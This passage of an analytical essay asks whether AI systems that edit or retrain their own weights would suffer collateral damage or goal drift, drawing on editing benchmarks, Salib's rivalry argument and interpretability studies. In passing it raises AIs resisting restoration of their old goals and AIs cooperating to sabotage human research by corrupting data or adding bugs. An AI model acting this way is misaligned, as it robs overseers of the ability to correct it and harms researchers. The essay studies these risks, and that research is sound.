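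The evidence about goals is weaker. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it express hostility to people when asked about unrelated subjects, so dispositions evidently share weights with skills. But a tendency to give hostile answers is not necessarily a goal in Bostrom's sense, something an agent would plan to achieve. An agent could also write its goals in a separate document, as Omohundro's reasoning suggests, and leave that document unchanged when it updates its weights. It would still use its weights to interpret the document, so an update could change what it took a word such as "harm" to mean.

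Current systems almost certainly don't know everything that a change to themselves will affect. In WeightBench, the Claude models did no better than guessing when they had to judge whether a network lacked a skill or only had it blocked. But this is a weak claim, since any gap in an agent's knowledge makes it true. The practical risk depends on how much damage the agent fails to foresee. The agent can reduce that amount by trying each change on a copy, and a far more capable agent might foresee much more.

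The evidence is strongest for gaps in testing. OpenAI's release tests did not measure flattery, and the company released a model that flattered its users. One agent pruned a language model and kept its text-matching score within the set limit, but the pruned model solved fewer equations correctly. A self-improving agent might understand its own needs better than a developer does, but it would still have to find a way to test each of them.

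Damage is possible but not certain. Many of the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared gained more answers than they lost. But even small losses can add up for an agent that updates itself often. With replay of four tasks, the largest model in one of Cho and colleagues' experiments kept 96% of its correct answers on the held-out tests. If every update had the same effect independently, the model would keep 66% of the original answers after ten updates and 44% after twenty. These estimates are probably too low, because answers that survive one update may be more likely than average to survive the next, and later training can restore some of the lost ones.

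Whether an update is worth the risk depends on the size of the gain and the loss. Suppose an update brings a gain G and has a probability p of causing a loss L. The agent's tests catch the damage with probability d, and it then undoes the update. The expected value is

(1 − pd) G − p(1 − d) L

Suppose a change has a gain of 5, a possible loss of 10 and a 20% chance of causing damage, and tests catch half of the damage. If the agent discards changes that fail the tests, the expected net gain is 3.5, so it should try the change. Collateral damage is therefore a reason to test thoroughly and choose changes with few side effects, but it isn't by itself a reason to stop improving.

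### Losing an ability and losing a goal

The result can be different when a goal is at stake, because an agent with the wrong goal might waste everything it later achieves. If the possible loss is 1,000 and the chance of damage only 2%, the same formula gives about −5. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

A changed goal is also harder to correct than a weakened skill. An agent that has become worse at arithmetic still has the same goals, so it has a reason to find the fault and restore its old weights. An agent whose goal has changed will judge the update by the new goal. If Bostrom is right about goal-content integrity, it will also have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old one. Further training on a few harmless examples can reduce the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but in those experiments people, not the model, decided to retrain.

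The decision to keep or undo an update should therefore rest with something the update has not changed, such as an earlier copy of the AI, a fixed program or a person. Yao's automatic repair program, which undoes edits that do too much harm, works this way.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues more generally that some part of a system must stay the same while it modifies the rest. One of his examples is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that keeps the background for its proofs fixed and rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. If a system can also change how it tells its old and new states apart, Perrier argues, it may have no stable basis for recognising itself as the same system. His argument is mathematical and philosophical, so it doesn't establish how often a real update would disturb such a check.

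It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which kind of damage has occurred. A medical assistant might start recommending a dangerous combination of drugs because it has lost the information that they interact, or because it gives less weight to the patient's welfare.

### Salib's argument about rivals

The law professor Peter Salib also thinks a capable AI would hesitate to improve itself, but for a different reason. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an improved AI would threaten the original just as advanced AI threatens people. Salib notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, because the argument requires only that AIs act as if they had such states.

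Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to help it. If it tells the new AI to collect steel, the new AI may dismantle the original's hardware to get it. Giving the new AI a copy of the original's objective may not solve the problem. If that objective rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for materials.

The original AI could try to avoid this by giving both AIs the same objective. Salib replies that training can produce goals that differ from the objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he cites, an AI was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where there were never more keys than chests. It learned to collect all the keys, and kept doing so in a world with twice as many keys as chests. Similarly, the original AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the improved one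 learned to value casting them.

Salib argues that whether an AI acts on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Initial estimate of danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Starts improving, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
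| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might cooperate to hold back human researchers, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

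Collateral damage and rivalry can occur separately. An update that makes an agent worse at French and no better at anything else damages the agent but doesn't create a rival. An agent can also create a rival without changing its own weights, by training a highly capable successor with different goals. The threat from a rival grows with the size of the improvement, while collateral damage can occur without any improvement. Both arguments apply when an agent retrains itself and its goals change, a case that Salib also discusses.

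### Objections to Salib

Salib assumes that an AI must understand its own goals before it can deliberately improve itself. SEAL shows that a model can learn to write better training data for itself inside a program that people designed, apparently without needing such understanding. Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes tool-like systems of this kind, so SEAL is not a counterexample to his argument. But this exclusion makes the plateau he predicts less relevant to current development, where people still decide which models to train.

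An AI that recognises the risk may still take it. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the danger, but people can explain it too, and they continue to build more capable systems. He attributes this partly to competition, which might affect AIs as well. He also says developers are likely to stop running obsolete models. An AI that expects to be replaced anyway might prefer a successor that shares some of its goals to one that shares none.

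Another objection is that many improvements create no serious rival. An AI could get faster hardware, or run copies of itself that are automatically deleted after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he suggests a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. That concern is less convincing for modest gains in speed. An AI could make the safer improvements first and use them to work on alignment.

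It could also proceed in small steps and keep backups. A changed AI might refuse to restore the old version, so the original could stay in control while it tests an improved copy. The tests would have to detect changed goals, which is difficult for the reasons already given. Salib's argument gives an AI good reason to hesitate before major retraining, but it is a weak basis for predicting that progress will stop at human level.

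### Four routes to improvement

An AI could edit its own weights, train itself further, train a successor, or improve the code and tools it works with. These routes carry different risks, and developers use some more than others.

| Route | Main risk | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Editing its own weights | Damage to related knowledge, or collapse after many edits | Experiments |
| Further training | Forgetting and changed dispositions | Routine, directed by people |
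| Training a successor from scratch | Missing abilities or different goals | Routine, directed by people |
| Improving code and tools | Software faults and misleading instructions | Common, usually directed by people |

The argument from collateral damage applies most directly to editing. An agent that edits itself can also damage the abilities it needs to notice the mistake, so editing a copy is safer. One language model became more accurate by rewriting some of its own weights, but agents in WeightBench mostly failed at repairs.

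Further training carries similar risks, but researchers know more about how to reduce them. Replay, a KL penalty and a suitable learning rate all help. These findings also apply to many models that developers present as new, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, because their training started from an older model's weights.

A successor that starts from random weights has no earlier learning to lose. It can learn old and new material together, which prevented the overwriting in McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment. But it won't automatically inherit the abilities or goals of the AI that trained it, so Salib's argument is strongest in this case.

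Existing models can influence a successor by writing some of its training data. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib says that leading laboratories were taking this approach seriously because they might run short of human text, and that they were also building models to help with AI research. Model-written data can pass on unwanted traits, as the "evil" model's lists of numbers did in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

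Improving code and tools leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting. Omohundro expected that an AI unable to change its own code might add a new layer on top of it or build other programs to do the work. Adding information to a prompt is a simple version of this, and LLaMA inferred the consequences of a new fact better with this method than after a ROME edit. A prompt can have side effects too, but deleting a sentence from it is easier than repairing a network. An agent that wanted to avoid collateral damage would probably improve its tools first, and retrain a copy of itself only if that wasn't enough.

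## Do the side effects of crude edits predict what a superintelligence would face?

Nearly all the evidence on collateral damage comes from people, programs and fairly weak agents changing networks much smaller than the leading ones. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, might change its own weights with much more skill, but if it still ran on a trained network, its abilities would probably share weights. Whether its changes did lasting harm would depend on how well it could foresee and test for side effects, and today's experiments are weak evidence about that.

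The prediction applies only to changes to existing weights, not to a successor trained from scratch. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor without human involvement, and says this has not been achieved and is not inevitable.

### What would have to carry over

For a change to do damage that nobody notices, it must have a harmful side effect, the editor must fail to foresee it, and the tests must fail to catch it. The chance of this happening is

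P(unnoticed damage) = P(side effect) × P(not foreseen, given a side effect) × P(not caught, given that nobody foresaw it)

If, to use invented numbers, half of all changes cause side effects, the editor fails to foresee 80% of those, and tests miss half of the unforeseen ones, then one change in five does unnoticed damage. If the editor learned to foresee 99% of side effects, that would fall to one in 400 with the same network and tests. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to suffer today's rate of damage therefore has to argue that overlapping weights, ignorance of what the weights do and gaps in testing would all persist. Showing that one of them would nearly disappear is enough to reject that prediction.

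These probabilities are not independent, though. Editors design tests around what they expect to go wrong, so a side effect that nobody foresaw is also likely to escape the tests. The chance of an unforeseen side effect escaping would probably rise as foresight improved, because those still unforeseen would be the most obscure.

### Overlap belongs to the network

When ROME edits a fact, every other fact's output changes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the edited one. A more intelligent editor could choose a different update to avoid this, but only if the weight matrix has free directions. Suppose the matrix takes vectors of d numbers as input, and the network relies on its outputs for n linearly independent vectors. To leave those outputs unchanged, an update must stay in the null space of the n vectors, as AlphaEdit's updates do, which leaves d − n free directions. If d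 = 4,096, there are 96 free directions when n = 4,000 but none when n = 4,096, at which point even a superintelligence could not change the matrix without altering at least one of those outputs.

An editor can sometimes get around this limit by changing several layers so that their effects cancel, accepting disturbances too small to alter any answer, or adding new weights. It is unclear how close large networks come to the limit. Marek and colleagues found signs of it in small, heavily trained models but did not measure the spare room in large ones.

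Some networks have very little overlap. In the experiments that introduced weight-space programming, GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. An engineer who wanted to change the paddle's behaviour could see which weights to leave alone.

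*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a real tractor steered by a network whose weights a language model wrote. It contrasts such networks with trained controllers, in which every weight is in use and nobody can explain why any single weight has its value. A superintelligence that kept a network of today's kind would therefore still face overlap, but one that had redesigned itself might not.

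### How little today's editors understand

ROME relies mainly on statistics from Wikipedia text to determine what to preserve. The damage it does is good evidence of what happens when an editor knows very little. Language models that edit weights can use more information, but so far their understanding looks shallow.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, and no tools. Claude did some calculations well. It inferred from one network's stored statistics that the network had been trained for about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs, it found that the weights divide the ten outputs into a group of four and a group of six, which correspond to the vehicles and the animals.

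Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. The model still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes that it interpreted, because it relied on the usual order of the labels. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. One output in that network responded to a feature that was most active for trees, and the model labelled it "frog". Most of these results come from single runs. Ahmed did not test editing, but he warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search rather than by understanding.

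Astra had similar trouble with three games that Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play. It reliably identified the board's layout but missed most of the rules unrelated to position. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but incorrectly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it.

The same researchers trained small language models to write gibberish after a certain keyword and asked Astra to tell these models from clean ones by reading the weights. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, but in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end, a score that guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. It never found the keyword. To foresee the side effects of its own edit, an agent would have to do something close to the test with late poisoning, which compared a model with a slightly altered version of it.

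These abilities are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, whereas Opus 5, from July 2026, named the game correctly for 28 of 29. The task is easier than it sounds, because a simple heat map of the first layer shows a person much of the board. Ahmed also cites Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights with some help from code, which simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. Today's ignorance is therefore poor evidence that the problem can't be solved.

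But as a system that edits itself grows, it also has a larger network to understand. The models that Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (Hindustan Times, 2026). A network with ten times as many features has about a hundred times as many pairs of features that could interfere with each other. Most of those pairs probably never matter, but the increase is one reason a more capable editor won't necessarily find its own weights easier to understand.

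Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks react less predictably to changes. Misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code often grew with model size, while forgetting usually shrank.

A superintelligence might not need to understand every weight to avoid damage. *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, a position paper, argues that networks that perform well lie in small, highly structured regions of the space of possible weights. An editor that had learned the structure of such a region might be able to change a network's weights while staying inside it, so that the network still performed well. As evidence, the paper cites programs that generate weights, which often match the performance of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also has side effects, so matching its performance on a task is weak evidence that an edit has none.

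### Could a superintelligence understand or replace its weights?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to overcome this ignorance eventually. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. But they think a smarter AI might learn to understand and edit its weights, or work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI. They give no date or detailed method, so they argue that such control is possible without showing how complete it would be.

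They also expect the AI to repair only what it considers a flaw. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of the supplement, describes a hypothetical AI with an impulse towards curiosity. The AI might remove the impulse and calculate the value of new information instead. Because it intended the change, it would have lost nothing by its own standards, although its developers might have wanted to keep the curiosity. Greater skill at editing would reduce accidents, but it wouldn't make the intended changes safe for people.

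A 2023 forum post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, suggests how an AI could replace its weights:

1. The AI works out which algorithms its network has learned.
2. It writes them as ordinary code and uses the code in place of some or all of the network.
3. It improves the code directly, without expensive training.

The author's example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out its method, which was far more complicated than the few lines of code that would do the same job. The author assumes that much of an AI's thinking could be simplified in this way. The shakiest assumption, the author admits, is that the resulting code would run efficiently on available hardware.

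One commenter objects that arithmetic is a special case. Perception and planning depend on a vast number of connections between meanings, and the commenter thinks networks already handle these about as efficiently as possible. Fixed code would also give up a network's ability to keep learning. The author replies that there may be better designs that training can't reach by small steps. Neither has direct evidence about most kinds of thinking.

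Another commenter doubts that a network could interpret itself at all. Networks store more features than they have neurons, so a full interpretation would need a larger network, which would need a still larger one to interpret it. This objection isn't decisive, because an AI could study one part at a time and keep notes in a file, much as programmers document software too large for anyone to remember. However, collateral damage comes from interactions between parts, which descriptions of each part alone may leave out.

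### Would a rewrite lose abilities?

Rewriting a network as code avoids disturbing old weights, but anything the AI fails to translate is lost. Goworek and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and Astra each translate Astra's Breakout network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written that network by turning simple rules into weights, so the translators only had to recover those rules, whereas a trained network may contain no such simple program.

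Recognising handwritten digits is a task that is hard to reduce to rules. Goworek and colleagues compared three classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on 60,000 images | 96.7 |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0 |
| Networks written by Astra without seeing any images, average of three | 49.6 |

Classifying an image by comparing it with ten average images is easy to understand, but it is almost 15 points less accurate than the trained network. Astra's networks did even worse. Astra's attempt wasn't a fair test of a rewrite, because it had no trained network to translate and couldn't test its work. A superintelligence could translate a trained network and test the result, and there are surely readable programs more accurate than the average-image method. The result still suggests that an ability is harder to write down when nobody can state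 the rules behind it.

An AI that rewrites itself has one advantage over an AI learning something new. It can keep the original and compare the two versions on any input, without an answer key. Suppose they disagree on a share q of inputs. The chance that n random comparisons all miss the disagreement is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If two systems disagree on a fraction q of inputs, the AI needs about 3/q random comparisons to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. If the 49,189 Breakout states on which the program and the network matched were a random sample of the states that matter, the two would probably disagree on fewer than about one state in 16,000. To test an ability needed for only one input in a million, the AI would need about three million comparisons.

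### Rare failures and repeated changes

A more capable system could run many more tests, but people might also use it much more. After n random tests without a failure, up to about 3/n of its later answers could still be wrong. If it passes three million tests and then gives three billion answers, about 3,000 of them could be wrong. Random tests also can't represent situations that have not yet occurred, such as the system having the power to stop anyone from switching it off.

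An editor that understood its change could look for damage where it expected trouble, which would be more efficient than testing at random. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture fully determine its behaviour on every possible input, so reading them could in principle reveal what a finite set of tests misses. But source code also determines everything a program does, and programmers still find many faults only by running it.

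An AI made of readable code might be able to prove that some changes are safe. But a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that accepted only what it could prove would have trouble approving a successor that relied on the same kind of proof.

Small risks can add up over many changes. If each change has an independent 1% chance of doing unnoticed damage, the chance that at least one of 100 changes does so is

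1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Different assumptions give very different results:

| Risk of unnoticed damage from each change | Chance of at least one case in 100 changes |
|---|---|
| 1%, independent | 63% |
| 0.1%, independent | 10% |
| 1% at first, halving every 10 changes | 14% |
| 1% at first, doubling every 20 changes | Over 99% |
| 1%, but either every change does damage or none does | 1% |

Independence is doubtful because the same agent would make all the changes, probably with similar methods and tests. Tests that miss one kind of damage once will miss it again. Damage would then tend to cluster, so a series with no damage is more likely than the 63% figure implies, but a series with some damage would tend to have more of it.

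The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. It could rise as the weights drift. During one series of MEMIT edits, a matrix in GPT-J grew to more than 50 times its original size. Damage to the agent's judgement could also make it worse at checking later changes. But the agent could learn from its mistakes and improve its tests, and the risk could then fall fast enough that even an endless series of changes would probably be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect small differences to compound when an AI starts to modify itself, but they support this with an analogy to formative thoughts in childhood, not with measurements.

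The calculation also treats a forgotten date and a changed goal as the same kind of event, and it leaves out later repairs. It shows why a risk that seems negligible for one update may matter over many, but it doesn't estimate the risk to a superintelligence.

### Do more capable agents do less damage?

The WeightBench repair tasks provide a small test of the view that better agents make cleaner edits, because an agent's score falls when its edit lowers performance elsewhere. Marasini and colleagues report scores of 0.300 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.381 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.404 for Opus 5.5. The scores rise with model size, which seems to support that view.

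But the score combines improvement and damage. Suppose all the tasks were alike and we ignore the minor penalties. If Haiku and Opus both achieved half of the possible improvement, their scores would mean that Haiku did 23% damage and Opus 10%. If both did 15% damage, Haiku would have achieved 42% of the possible improvement and Opus 56%. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the average scores.

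The models' ranking also depends on the four tasks about reasoning loops. Without them, Sonnet leads Opus, and Haiku's score of about 0.43 is close behind Opus's 0.46. Opus's score may understate its performance, because across the whole benchmark the automatic audit gave 11 Opus runs a score of zero, but only one Sonnet run.

Three scores on small networks are far too few to extrapolate from. The score rises by 0.081 from Haiku to Sonnet and by 0.023 from Sonnet to Opus, but nobody knows how far apart the models are in relevant ability. The scores fit both a curve that levels off just above 0.4 and one that climbs to 1. A prediction about a superintelligence editing itself would also have to extrapolate to a far more capable editor and a far larger network than any in the benchmark, whose largest network has 7 billion weights.

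Marasini and colleagues report that when the agents tried to repair language models, none came close to a fix found by gradient descent. Gradient descent requires no understanding of what individual weights do, so at present an editor can do better with a good optimiser than with an agent's understanding of the network. The gains in sequential editing also came mainly from better calculations. These results are good evidence that today's rate of damage isn't fixed, but they don't show what greater intelligence would add.

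Astra's repair of the looping Qwen3.5-0.8B is a promising case. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the small model's score for following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the edit targeted mathematics. But before the edit, 93% of the model's answers in the mathematics tests had hit the length limit. A model that fails so often has few correct answers to lose, and stopping the loops probably helped it follow instructions too. Astra raised the mathematics score of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that seldom loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

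### Observations that would favour each side

The case that a superintelligence would face similar side effects would be stronger if more capable agents kept doing about the same damage for the same improvement. To test this, researchers would need to give each generation of agents the same networks to repair and report damage separately from improvement. The case would also be stronger if one agent did more damage as it edited larger networks, or if agents editing networks of their own size did no less damage as they became more capable. It would also help if outsiders who wrote tests after an edit kept finding losses the agent had neither predicted nor detected.

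Accurate predictions of an edit's side effects would be the best evidence that a superintelligence could avoid the damage that crude edits cause. Before making an edit, an agent could list the unrelated answers it expected to change, and researchers could check the list against thousands of questions the agent had not seen. Success across several kinds of network would suggest that the agent understood the weights and had not just found a good edit by trial and error.

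Replacing an ordinary trained language model with a readable program would be even more striking if the program matched the model on rare inputs and could still learn. So would a long series of self-modifications in which independent tests found less damage with each change.
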